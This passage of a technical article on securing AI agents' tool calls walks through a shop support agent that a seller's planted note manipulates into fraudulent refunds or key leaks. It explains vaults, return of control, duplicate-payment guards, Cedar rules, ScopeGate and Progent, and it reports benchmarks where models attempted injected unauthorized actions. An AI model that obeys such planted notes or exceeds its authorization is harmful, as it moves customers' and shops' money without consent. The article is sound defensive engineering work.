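The second rule means the refund call can't wait for the application's approval. By the time the application receives the model's answer, the payment service has already paid the seller, so any check has to be in the gateway, the function or the backend. Bedrock also supports only gateways that authenticate callers by AWS role, so the request doesn't carry Ana's token and the gateway has no token to exchange.

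Bedrock's server-side tools are therefore a reasonable choice for looking up opening hours but a poor one for refunds. AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* lists having the application run the tool as the option for most use cases.

### A vault for each customer

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent platform, keeps credentials out of the agent's definition. According to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, the developer lists the MCP servers by name and address when creating the agent, and supplies credentials only when starting a session. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a vault as the collection of credentials for one end user. OpenAI also offers vaults for its agents and likewise ties each credential to a server's address.

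The shop could use one agent definition for all 50,000 customers. When Ana opens the chat, the application starts a session and attaches her vault, which contains a token for the payment service. Anthropic adds the token whenever the agent connects to that service. The application picks the vault before the model reads the seller's note, so the note can't switch the session to another customer's vault.

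The token also stays out of the sandbox, the isolated container where the agent's code runs. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an April 2026 review by hi120ki, explains that a separate proxy fetches the token from the vault and makes the request, so the model never receives it. The review concludes that this design eliminates token theft by prompt injection. That holds for MCP servers, but Anthropic's documentation describes other cases where the protection is weaker.

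Environment variables are named values that command-line programs read when they start. If the agent needs a key for such a program, the sandbox contains only a meaningless placeholder, and Anthropic swaps in the real key as the request leaves. Some programs use their key to fetch a second, temporary token. Because the swap works only on outgoing requests, this token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to fetch such tokens themselves and put them in the vault.

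The request's body can also leak the key. Suppose the agent has a key for a note-taking service where the shop shares a page with its sellers. The seller's note tells the agent to write the value of the variable on that page. The agent has only the placeholder, but if the developer has allowed substitution in the body, Anthropic will replace it with the real key as the request is sent, and the seller can then read the key on the page. Restricting substitution to headers prevents this, but developers have to do so explicitly because Anthropic enables it in both headers and body by default.

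A token carries the same rights whichever vault holds it. The shop could put the same full-access key in every vault, and each refund call would still have access to 200,000 orders. Mixing shared and per-user vaults is also risky, because Anthropic uses the first match when a session has two vaults with credentials for the same server. If a developer lists a shared vault before Ana's, her calls will run under the shared key with no error.

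### Sandboxes and tunnels

A company may want Anthropic to run its agent without having access to the company's files. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported on two features for this, self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced the sandboxes as a public beta and the tunnels as a research preview.

With a self-hosted sandbox, the model and the agent loop stay at Anthropic, while the tools run on the customer's machines. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a worker, a program on the customer's side that collects jobs from a queue, runs each tool call locally and posts the result back. Anthropic still receives the inputs and outputs, because the model uses them to determine the next step. For example, if a tool reads an order from a database on the customer's premises, the order's contents go to Anthropic.

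The worker has a key for its queue. Developers create sessions with a different key, which Anthropic has them use from outside the worker's machine, so a break-in on that machine shouldn't expose it. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, the customer also becomes responsible for securing the sandbox's software and limiting its network connections.

An MCP tunnel lets Anthropic reach an MCP server inside a private network. A small program in the shop's network opens one outgoing connection, and the agent's calls arrive through it. The payment service needs no public address, which protects it from outside attackers.

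VentureBeat writes that the two features together move control of credentials to the network boundary. This is true of some sandboxes, such as those of the hosting company Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox. A tunnel by itself changes only the route a request takes, so the token in the vault still permits the same actions.

### What the shop gets in return

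The most obvious benefit is that the shop doesn't have to write the loop that receives each call, runs it and returns the result. Fewer trips between the platform and the application should also make answers faster, and AWS advertises lower latency but gives no figure.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the time until the first word of an answer fell by about 60% in the median case and by more than 90% in the slowest cases. Most of the drop seems to come from letting the model start before its container is ready, so it isn't evidence that platform execution makes the tool calls themselves faster.

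Central logs may be more valuable. Managed Agents adds every model call, tool call and result to a record outside the process that runs the agent. An investigator could use it to find the seller's note and the refund that followed. AWS can record who invoked the agent and when. But if the application uses its own AWS credentials, the log will list the application as the caller for all 50,000 customers, and the shop will need its own record to identify which invocations were Ana's.

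The platform can also make tool calls while the user is away. Another post in the series, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, describes agents that run on a schedule, for example to follow up on hiring decisions. A vault can include a refresh token, so these runs can use the customer's own permissions.

### If someone breaks into the platform

The developer has to trust the platform to protect the secrets, use them only for calls the model makes, and keep each customer's session separate. The platform also receives everything the tools return. Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the developer deletes them and lists Managed Agents as ineligible for HIPAA, the US rules on health data. A hospital bound by those rules couldn't run an assistant like Quarkslab's on Managed Agents with real patient records.

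An attacker who controlled the platform could write refund calls and send them with genuine credentials, without needing a prompt injection. The payment service couldn't distinguish these calls from legitimate ones, even if it checked every token correctly.

The damage depends on which credentials the platform can use at that moment. If it has service roles for all four functions, the damage covers all 450,000 operations. Separate vaults don't lower this if the shop has stored a refresh token for each customer, because the customers' combined rights add up to the same total. Separate vaults do protect against a manipulated chat, because only one customer's vault is attached to it.

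The shop can greatly reduce the exposure by not storing refresh tokens, which are optional. The application could instead give each session an access token that expires after an hour. If 200 chats are open when the attacker gets in, the usable tokens cover 1,800 operations. That number grows as new customers sign in, but the attacker can't reach the accounts of customers who don't. The drawback is that the agent can't act for those customers either.

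Anthropic protects its vaults with envelope encryption, which encrypts each secret with one key and that key with another. This makes a stolen copy of the storage useless on its own, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the proxy, because the proxy must decrypt the tokens to use them.

A self-hosted sandbox keeps local files and keys off the platform, but the worker still carries out the calls it finds in its queue. An attacker who can add calls to that queue could send the worker any command. The harm a command can do depends on the permissions and network access of the worker's machine, so the machine needs its own narrow role. Anthropic also offers a version of the whole service that customers run themselves, without Anthropic's servers, but they are then responsible for securing everything.

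For many shops, the platform will still be safer than their own servers. A team of two developers is unlikely to guard 50,000 tokens better than AWS or Anthropic does. The example shop already keeps its orders and functions on AWS, so using AgentCore gives AWS little new power. Using a vault at Anthropic, however, would add another company that can move the shop's money.

Limits in the backend work regardless of who runs the platform. If the payment service pays out no more than 2,000 euros a day at the agent's request, an attacker with every token in the vaults can get only about 57 refunds of 35 euros a day.

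## Handing the call back to the application

Under application execution, the shop's program runs the refund call and holds the credential for the payment service, so the platform doesn't need one. The shop also becomes responsible for matching each call to the right customer and making sure each refund goes out only once.

### Return of control

AWS calls this arrangement return of control. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a developer sorts an agent's functions into action groups and decides for each group whether Bedrock invokes a Lambda function or hands the call back. The shop could leave get_order with Lambda and have Bedrock hand back only issue_refund. Following the procedure in AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, Ana's refund would take five steps:

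1. The application sends Ana's message to Bedrock.
2. The model outputs the refund call, and Bedrock returns it to the application with an identifier called the invocationId.
3. The application sends the refund request to the payment service.
4. The application sends Bedrock a second request with the result, the same invocationId and the name of the action group.
5. The model reads the result and writes Ana an answer.

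The response in step 2 would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "returnControl": {
    "invocationInputs": [{
      "functionInvocationInput": {
        "actionGroup": "Refunds",
        "function": "issue_refund",
        "parameters": [
          {"name": "order_number", "type": "integer", "value": "48213"},
          {"name": "amount", "type": "number", "value": "35"}
        ]
      }
    }],
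    "invocationId": "refund-call-1"
  }
}
```

The tool call contains a function name and two values that the model chose. It doesn't include Ana's name or customer number, so the application must already know whose chat this is.

The invocationId links a result to a call, but Bedrock has no way to check that the result is true, whether it reports the weather or a refund. In AWS's example, an agent that suggests activities requests the weather, the application returns one sentence about rain in Seattle, and the agent then suggests staying indoors.

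Bedrock also ignores any new user message in a request that returns a result. If Ana types a second question while the refund is running, the application has to send it separately, or the model won't receive it.

AWS has since renamed this product Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic, and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, accounts that used it in the previous 12 months can continue as before, and there is no planned end date. The rule applies to each account, so a shop that opened a new account for testing couldn't create an agent there. AWS also froze the list of available models on 30 July, so a shop that stays will miss later improvements in how well models resist notes like the seller's.

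AWS recommends moving to AgentCore, whose managed harness became generally available in June 2026 (AWS, *AgentCore harness in now generally available*, 2026). AWS names the harness's inline functions as the equivalent of return of control. However, the instructions for migrating by hand map action groups in general to gateway tools, so a developer who applies that mapping to every group would accidentally move issue_refund to platform execution.

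### How current platforms hand over a call

AWS defines an inline function (*HarnessInlineFunctionConfig*) with only the tool's name, a description for the model and a schema for the arguments. The definition has no field for a backend's address or a credential, so someone who copied it would learn what the shop's agent can request but couldn't make those requests themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar arrangements, which OpenAI's *Functions*, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and Anthropic's *Session event stream* describe. The names differ, but each platform gives the application an identifier to return with the result:

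| Platform | Signal that a call needs the application | Identifier returned with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Agents Classic | `returnControl` in the response | `invocationId` |
| AgentCore inline functions | stop reason `tool_use` | `toolUseId`, in the same `runtimeSessionId` |
| OpenAI Agents API | event `agent.session.requires_action` | `turn_id` and `call_id` |
| Claude Messages API, client tools | stop reason `tool_use` | `tool_use_id` |
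| Claude Managed Agents, custom tools | event `agent.custom_tool_use` | `custom_tool_use_id` |

Unlike the others, the Messages API, Anthropic's basic interface for calling Claude, requires the application to store the conversation. The application resends the earlier messages with each request, including the model's calls and their results. AgentCore keeps the conversation in the session. AWS says that if the application sends back its own copy of the model's call, the harness ignores that copy and uses the stored one.

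This matters if a developer lets the customer's browser store the conversation. With the Messages API, Ana could then add a tool call and result that never happened, such as a warehouse report confirming that the lamp was broken, and the model would read them as part of the history. The shop should keep the conversation on its own server.

The application also has to determine when a call is ready to run. AgentCore sends the arguments in fragments, and AWS's sample program collects them and waits for the stop reason before acting. A response from Claude that reaches its length limit can end in the middle of a call. In that case, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to repeat the request with a higher limit. With Claude Managed Agents, by contrast, the application can run a custom tool as soon as the event for it arrives.

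OpenAI warns that a function call in the session's history doesn't prove that the platform is still waiting for a result. The session lists the calls that still need results separately, as required actions. An application that restarted and ran every refund call in the history would pay Ana's old refunds again.

Anthropic says that the vast majority of Claude's tool use goes to functions that developers write and run themselves. It also publishes ready-made descriptions for a few common tools, including bash, which runs shell commands. In the Messages API, the application runs these tools too, though developers could easily assume that Anthropic does. Running bash on the shop's web server would put a shell next to the payment credential, creating the same danger as the shell in AgentCore's harness.

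### Responses with both kinds of call

An agent can have some tools that the platform runs and others that the application runs, and the model may call both kinds in one response. Suppose Ana adds that her parcel was late. Claude responds by calling web search, which Anthropic runs, to look for news about the carrier, and issue_refund, which the shop runs.

Anthropic's API then returns the response without running the search. The stop reason is `tool_use`, as for any client tool, so the application can tell that the search is pending only because its call has no matching result. The application runs the refund and returns the result. Anthropic then runs the search, and the model continues.

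The refund therefore goes out before anyone has seen the search results. If the shop refunds late parcels only when the carrier was at fault, the refund function has to enforce that condition, because the model requested the refund without the search results.

The follow-up message must contain one result for each of the application's own calls and nothing else, and the request must include the same list of tools as before. If a developer adds a sentence after the results or leaves out the search tool, the request fails. By then the shop has already paid, and a program that restarts the whole turn after the error may pay twice.

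In AgentCore, if the model calls two inline functions in a row, the application can return both results together. If a tool that the harness runs comes between them, the application has to wait for a second handover before it returns the second result.

Splitting one decision between the application and the platform can also leave a gap. AWS suggests inline functions for human approval, and its sample defines one called approve_purchase. If the shop copied this as approve_refund but left issue_refund with the platform, the approval would just be text that the model reads before choosing its next call. The seller's note could lead the model to call issue_refund without approval, so the code that pays the refund has to check for approval itself.

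Claude Managed Agents has a different kind of pause, in which the platform waits for the application to confirm a call before running it. The application replies with "allow" or "deny", and the platform runs the call if it's allowed. The shop can therefore block a call, but the platform still needs a credential for the backend.

### Taking the customer from the login

Suppose a developer wants issue_refund to check who owns an order, and adds a customer number to the function's arguments so that the code has something to compare. In pseudocode:

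```
# Faulty: the model supplies the customer number
function issue_refund(call):
    customer = call.arguments.customer_number
    order = orders.find(call.arguments.order_number)
    if order is missing or order.customer != customer:
        return error("No such order for this customer.")
    return payments.refund(order.number, call.arguments.amount, ADMIN_KEY)
```

The model supplies both numbers, so comparing them does not make the call secure. The seller knows the customer number of his second account and can put it in the note. If the model copies it into the call with order 73310, the numbers match and the shop pays.

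```
# Correct: the customer number comes from the login
function issue_refund(call, login):
    customer = login.customer_number
    order = orders.find(call.arguments.order_number)
    if order is missing or order.customer != customer:
        return error("No such order for this customer.")
    token = exchange_token(login, "payments", "refunds.create")
    return payments.refund(order.number, call.arguments.amount, token)
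```

Here `login` is the record the application made when Ana signed in. The model can't change it, and the function no longer takes a customer number as an argument. A call for order 73310 fails because Ana didn't place that order. The code also exchanges Ana's login for a narrow token, so the payment service can repeat the check. The amount still comes from the model, and this code doesn't limit it.

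The error message is the same for an order that doesn't exist and an order that belongs to someone else. The message goes back to the model, which may repeat it in the chat, so a more precise one would let a customer find out which order numbers are real.

### Finding the right login

The correct version works only if the application passes in the right login. On a simple website, Ana's browser sends a cookie with each message, and the application uses it to find her login. It then looks up the platform session it opened for her. The application shouldn't let the browser choose the session, because Ana could then send the identifier of another customer's chat.

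Larger shops often have a separate worker program for slow jobs, and OpenAI's documentation lists such a worker as one of the places where a function can run. The worker receives a call and a session identifier, but no cookie. So when the chat starts, the application has to record which customer the platform session belongs to, in a table that the worker can read and the model can't write to.

People also sign out in the middle of a chat. Suppose Ana requests the refund on a library computer and signs out while the call is waiting, and Ben then signs in to the shop in the same browser. If the application uses whoever is signed in when the call runs, Ana's call runs with Ben's rights. The call should stay linked to Ana, and the application should refuse it if her login has ended. Ben also needs a new platform session, because otherwise the model will answer him with Ana's conversation in its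 context.

AgentCore keeps a separate long-term memory for each user, but it identifies the user by an actor ID that the caller supplies. The application should take this ID from the login as well. If the application sends Ana's ID in Ben's chat, the model may receive facts learned from Ana.

### An administrator key in the application

A developer might think that a call is safe because it runs on the shop's own server. The faulty code above ran there too, with an administrator key. Using the same count of operations as before, the agent's reach in one chat depends on the credential and not on who runs the call:

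| Who runs the calls | One credential with full rights | Ana's rights, enforced by the backends |
|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | 950,000 | 9 |
| Application | 950,000 | 9 |

Moving the administrator key from the platform to the application protects it from a thief who copies the platform's secrets. But an attacker who controls the platform doesn't need the key, because he can write refund calls and wait for the application to run them. If the application accepts any order number, he can refund all 200,000 orders through a single open chat.

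If the application identifies the customer from the login, the same attacker can use only the rights of customers who are chatting at the time. The same limit applies when the platform holds a short-lived token for each chat, but here the tokens never leave the shop's own systems, so the shop can end the attack by switching off the program that runs the calls.

### Results from the customer's browser

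So far the application has been a program on the shop's server, but some platforms also let an app on the user's device run a call. Google Cloud's *Client function tools* gives examples such as opening a settings screen or reading the battery level, which a remote server can't easily do. The session pauses until the app sends a response with the call's identifier and the tool's name.

The customer controls that device. Anyone with a little technical skill can change what a web page sends, so a result from Ana's browser is no more trustworthy than something Ana typed herself. The matching identifier only shows that the result answers the right call.

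If the shop ran get_order in the browser, Ana could change the price of the lamp in the result from 35 to 350 euros, and the model could reasonably request a refund of 350. She could also report that a successful refund had failed. An agent with permission to offer vouchers might then give her one as compensation, on top of the refund.

Customers can also use any credential stored in their browser themselves. Ana's own token does little harm there if the backends enforce her permissions, because she could do the same things through the website. An administrator key would let her refund every order in the shop without going through the agent.

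Calls that open the returns page or scroll to an order can run in the browser. For anything that affects money, the server should run the call and read the facts from its own database. That protects the shop even when the model has already received a false result. If issue_refund looks up order 48213 on the server and rejects any refund larger than what the customer paid, the forged price of 350 euros doesn't help Ana.

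### A crash between the refund and the reply

Suppose the application sends Ana's refund to the payment service, which pays her 35 euros. The application then crashes before it reports the result to the platform. The session is still waiting for that result, so when the application restarts, it finds the call among those that need one. If it runs the call again, Ana gets another 35 euros.

AgentCore's rule against duplicate results doesn't prevent this. According to AWS, a duplicate or replayed result can't resume a paused session. But the harness hasn't received a result for this call yet, so when the application runs the second refund and sends its result, the harness accepts it.

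The rule addresses a different problem, which is the conversation receiving two results for one call. It wouldn't prevent a double payment even if two workers picked up the same call and both paid. The harness would accept one result and reject the other, but only after the money had left, and the chat would show a single refund. Claude Managed Agents has the same limitation. Anthropic says that its server accepts a second result for a call but that the result has no effect. That is true of the session, but the second payment would still affect Ana's bank account.

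The protection has to come from the application's own records. For functions with side effects, OpenAI advises developers to store each result permanently under the session, turn and call identifiers. The shop can go a little further and make an entry before it contacts the payment service, so that a restarted application can tell how far it got:

| Entry for this call | What may have happened | What the application should do |
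|---|---|---|
| None | the crash came before the refund | run the refund |
| "Started", with no result | the refund may have gone out | ask the payment service |
| A saved result | the refund is finished | send the saved result again |

The entry has to be in a database that survives the crash, and the database should reject a second entry for the same call. Then, when two workers pick up Ana's refund, only one can create the entry and pay the refund.

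The middle row is the difficult one. OpenAI also says to check the outcome before running such a function again, but the check can mislead. If the first worker is slow rather than dead, the payment service may correctly report that no refund exists, then receive the first worker's request a second later. The best solution is for the application to send the call's identifiers with the refund request and for the payment service to pay at most once for each set of identifiers. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once, so the application can safely repeat it whenever the outcome is unclear.

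If the payment service can't do this, the shop should send the unclear cases, which should be few, to a member of staff.

The identifiers need care on each platform. In Bedrock Agents Classic, one invocationId covers a list that can hold several calls. If the shop used only the invocationId as its key, it might treat two valid refunds as one and leave a customer unpaid. Adding each call's position in the list to the key prevents this.

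With the Messages API, the application should save the model's response before running any call in it. Otherwise, a crash can destroy the only copy of the call's identifier. The restarted application would have to resend Ana's message to the model, which would produce a refund call with a new identifier, and the shop's records would show no earlier attempt.

A platform can also reject a result for reasons unrelated to the refund, such as its size. OpenAI limits a result to 4 MiB, about four million characters of plain text. If a result exceeds the limit, the application should shorten the saved copy and resend it under the same identifiers, without running the function again.

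Records of this kind can't catch every duplicate. Suppose the payment service pays Ana but answers so slowly that the application reports an error to the model. The model may try again with a new call, which has a new identifier and so looks like a separate refund. To catch this, the payment service needs its own rule that refunds on an order can't total more than the customer paid. Ana paid 35 euros for the lamp and has already received 35 back, so the second refund fails.

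Retries can also come from the framework around the model. AWS's *AgentCore harness* explains that the harness is built on Strands Agents, an open-source framework, and that developers can export a harness to Strands code when they need more control. In Strands Agents, developers can attach code to the end of a tool call and have it set a flag that makes the agent run the tool again. This is useful for a search that timed out, but for issue_refund it is safe only if the function checks its records first.

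### What the harness can know about a refund

In September 2026, AWS added lifecycle hooks to the harness. A hook lets the developer react at a fixed point in the agent's work, such as before or after a tool call. The tool-call hooks also work for inline functions, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A hook that invokes a Lambda function can deny a call, but one that uses a notification service can only report it.

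AWS tells developers to read separate guidance before they use the `after_tool_call` event as an authorization or audit signal for an inline function, for example as a record of every refund.

The harness doesn't run the inline function, so its record of the refund comes from what the application sends back. After the crash described above, the payment service has paid the refund but the harness has no result. If a browser ran the call and sent a false result, the harness has a result for a refund that never took place. An audit based on the harness's events would be wrong in both cases.

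The event is also unsuitable for authorization, because the application may already have paid by the time a result exists. Any refusal has to come before the application contacts the payment service.

For an audit, the payment service's log is much better evidence, since it records the money that moved. If the application sends the call's identifiers with each refund, the shop can compare that log with its table of calls every night. Two payments for one call would point to a fault in the duplicate protection. A payment with no matching call would be more serious, because it could mean that someone is using the credential without going through the agent.

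## Checking the individual call

The program that runs a refund call has the model's arguments before the payment service acts on them. Per-call authorization checks at that point, outside the model, whether this call with these arguments is allowed for this user now. Developers can easily mistake restrictions on the agent's tools and credentials for this check.

### A refund to the wrong account

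Suppose some customers' cards have expired, so the shop adds a third argument to issue_refund, the bank account that should receive the money. The seller rewrites his note to say that refunds for this faulty batch go through the manufacturer's account, followed by his own account number, and removes the mention of order 73310. The model then requests a refund of 35 euros for order 48213, payable to the seller.

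| Control | What it decides | The seller's call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool exposure | which functions the model can see and call | passes, because the agent needs issue_refund |
| Credential scope | what the backend accepts from this identity | passes, because Ana owns order 48213 |
| Per-call authorization | whether these arguments are acceptable for Ana now | fails, if the check compares the account with Ana's own |

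The delegated token and the ownership check that protected order 73310 don't stop this call. The order is Ana's and the amount is right, so only the destination shows that the call is wrong. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a similar example, a function called send_money. If a list of allowed tools includes it, the model can fill in any recipient.

AgentCore's `allowedTools` setting controls which tools the agent can call. It accepts tool names or patterns, so `@shop/get_*` would expose every function on the shop's server whose name starts with "get_". If a developer later adds get_payment_keys to that server, the agent can call it even though the setting hasn't changed. The setting doesn't cover commands run directly in the microVM, which AWS governs with a separate permission. Neither control can express a rule about bank accounts.

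### What the frameworks leave out

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three widely used packages for this gap. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are open-source frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of each package's public source code, looking for a check of the argument values between the model's output and the side effect. The check had to fail closed, meaning it blocks the call whenever it can't reach a decision.

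All three packages let developers choose which tools or actions to expose, but none includes such a check by default. LangChain looks up the function by name, usually validates the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value can't stop the call. They can also add a human approval step. LlamaIndex confirms that the function exists and calls it with whatever arguments the model supplied. With the Stripe toolkit, developers can limit the permitted actions and use a restricted key, but within those limits the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and redirect address the model supplies.

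Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a fixed tool call that changes a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code path executed the call against a mock backend, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit doesn't claim a vulnerability in any of the packages, and it didn't cover the software behind Stripe's own hosted MCP service. The frameworks' developers have a fair defence, since they can't know which accounts a particular shop may pay, but they could require a rule before any function that moves money will run. At present, an agent whose developer forgets the check still works in demonstrations, so the omission can go unnoticed.

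### Cheap models and expensive calls

How much this matters depends on how often models make unauthorized calls. In a companion benchmark, Mellafe Zuvic gave 27 models text that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

The rates behind the averages varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but some flagship models also had high rates. The wording of the attack mattered too. In a separate comparison, a Mistral model attempted 2.7% of unauthorized actions after a crude demand and 45.9% when the same demand looked like part of the job. The seller's story about the manufacturer's account also makes the demand look like part of the job.

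These are attempts in a sandbox, not breaches, and they come from one author's single-turn scenarios. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the two averages and grouped the models by their economics, without evidence of which companies use them. A particular shop's rate could be far lower. The comparison is still a useful warning, because a business would want a cheap model for a support chat with thousands of conversations a day. It may learn little about that model from reassuring results for the best ones.

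### The five checks in ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that examines each tool call before it runs. It contains no language model. Applied to the shop, its five checks would work like this:

| Check | Condition | For the seller's call |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the policy lists the function | issue_refund is on the list |
| Authorization | restricted arguments have approved values | the account isn't Ana's, so ScopeGate refuses |
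| Money ceiling | the amount is a finite number from zero to the limit | 35 euros would pass a limit of 200 |
| Idempotency | the call has a trusted key that guards against repeats | the application would supply one |
| Default deny | every earlier check has passed without an error | not reached |

The approved values must come from outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic rules out even a list that a model helped write before the conversation, because someone could have manipulated that model too. The shop could load the account Ana paid from when she signs in. If her card has expired, she could register a new account on the website, where the seller's note has no influence.

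ScopeGate refused all 48 test calls designed to evade its rules with changes such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and wrong data types. Writing these tests exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. In most programming languages, any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that refuses amounts greater than 200 will accept NaN. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number within the allowed range.

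In a second test, a GLM-5.2 model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and none succeeded. Nine rounds produced malformed output, and the remaining two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

This is good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly. It is much weaker evidence about a real shop, because the same person wrote both the control and the benchmark, and all the payments were simulated. The main test for wrongful refusals had only ten legitimate calls, all of which were allowed. If ScopeGate wrongly refused one legitimate call in five, it would still allow all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

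Approved lists sometimes block calls they should allow. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a list of known payees blocked a customer's legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary banking tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition. Both models had resisted the attacks without the list, so in this test the list only made the agent less useful.

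A list can also be too broad. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. In its banking tests it blocked every malicious call the benchmark counted, but injected payments still reached payees the user already knew. The shop would have this problem if it approved every account it has paid before, since it regularly pays its outside sellers, including this one. The list therefore has to contain only Ana's accounts.

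### One rule in Cedar

On AgentCore, the shop can write the check in Cedar, the policy language that the gateway evaluates before it invokes a tool. For refunds in whole euros, the rule could be:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-central-1:123456789012:gateway/shop-support"
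)
when {
  context.input.account == context.input.account_on_file &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, here a user who has presented a login token. The action is the function, and the resource is the gateway. Cedar's `when` clause adds conditions on the arguments, which are in `context.input`.

Cedar can't look up Ana's bank account, so an interceptor, the small program that runs before the rule, has to fetch the account number from the payment records and add it to the arguments as `account_on_file`. The interceptor must also overwrite any value already in that field, or the model could supply both account numbers, as in the faulty refund code.

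AWS explains that Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. But if no `forbid` rule matches, a single matching `permit` is enough to allow a request. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock*, apparently a repost of AWS's guide, starts with a broad rule that lets every signed-in user call every tool, then forbids particular uses. If the shop kept that broad rule and added the refund rule above, the refund rule would have no effect, because the broad rule would still permit a refund of 5,000 euros to the seller. The shop would need to delete the broad rule or write its limits as `forbid` rules.

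Small errors in a rule's wording matter too. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that allows refunds of "$500 or less", but its sample code permits only amounts below 500. The sample also has no lower limit, so a refund of minus 500 would satisfy its condition on the amount. AWS also offers to translate plain English into Cedar, but warns that the English must be clear and unambiguous. Someone should test the resulting rule with amounts just below, at and just above the limit.

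The gateway can run the rules in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records each decision but blocks nothing. HKU SPACE recommends starting there. This is a sensible way to find calls that the rules would wrongly refuse, as long as someone later switches to `ENFORCE`. Once enforcement is on, an administrator can stop all refunds immediately by adding one `forbid` rule, without changing any code.

### Rules written during the task

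A fixed rule suits the shop's refunds, but a general assistant may need different rules for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. As in Cedar, forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary software decides whether to allow each call, and the solver mentioned earlier checks whether a proposed change to the rules would permit more than the current rules do.

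In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, which is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. Once the agent learns that the account is named alice, Progent narrows the posting rule to allow only that recipient. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows send_email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent then finishes the summary.

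The current version of the study reports large reductions in successful attacks with GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules:

| Test | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote from the user's request before it had read anything untrusted. Those rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. The main results assume a careless user who approves every extension of the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each extension, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates were extensions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks unaided, but its attack success rate still fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

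Shi and colleagues also tested a defence that only hides tools. It stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work than per-call authorization, because it could only withhold a tool completely or allow it with any arguments.

Like MiniScope and PAuth, Progent treats the user as trusted, so a customer could ask for a refund that isn't due and the model would write rules that allow it. For such cases, Progent has fixed policies that override the generated ones, and the shop's 200-euro ceiling belongs among them. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need only the task's own permissions. For example, if a false note leads the agent to treat an undamaged lamp as broken, the resulting refund can satisfy every rule.

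### Ways around the check

Even a correct rule protects only the calls checked against it. That check usually runs in the gateway or the function's code if the platform executes the call, or in the code that receives the model's call and contacts the backend if the application does.

| Who runs the call | Place of the check | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | gateway | a tool connected directly to the harness, or a direct invocation of the Lambda function |
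| Platform | function's code | a stolen execution role, or another program allowed to send refunds |
| Application | code that handles the model's call | another part of the application that sends refunds, or a framework that runs tools automatically |
| Either | payment service | a payment made through some other service |

A developer can easily bypass the check in the first row by mistake. AWS lets developers connect an MCP server to the harness by its URL and says that simple cases don't need a gateway. The gateway's Cedar rules presumably don't check calls to that server. Inline functions also run outside the gateway, so a developer who moves issue_refund from the platform to the application has to move the check too.

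Progent has a comparable gap. Its proxy version sits between an existing agent and its MCP servers, and users can install it without changing the agent's code. But tools built into the agent don't pass through the proxy. Developers can cover those tools too by adding Progent to the agent itself, which takes a few lines of code.

The September survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six places for a check and finds that checks closer to the model have more information about the task but are easier to avoid than checks closer to the resource. In the survey's example, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and an invitation contains a request to email salary data to an outside address. The email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so without more information it has to either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A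 check in the agent's own loop could detect that the address came from the invitation, but it can't stop a second agent that contacts the email service directly.

The shop's payment service needs to verify the order, account and amount, because every refund goes through it. A check at the gateway or in the application can add rules that depend on the chat. In that case, only the program that runs this earlier check should hold the credential for sending refunds. The payment service will then refuse any call that bypasses that program, because the call won't carry a valid credential.

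### A new email address, then a new password

Some harmful actions consist entirely of acceptable calls. Suppose the shop adds two functions, change_email and send_reset_link. The second emails a password reset link to the customer's address on file. Both functions seem harmless, because customers often change their email addresses and forget their passwords.

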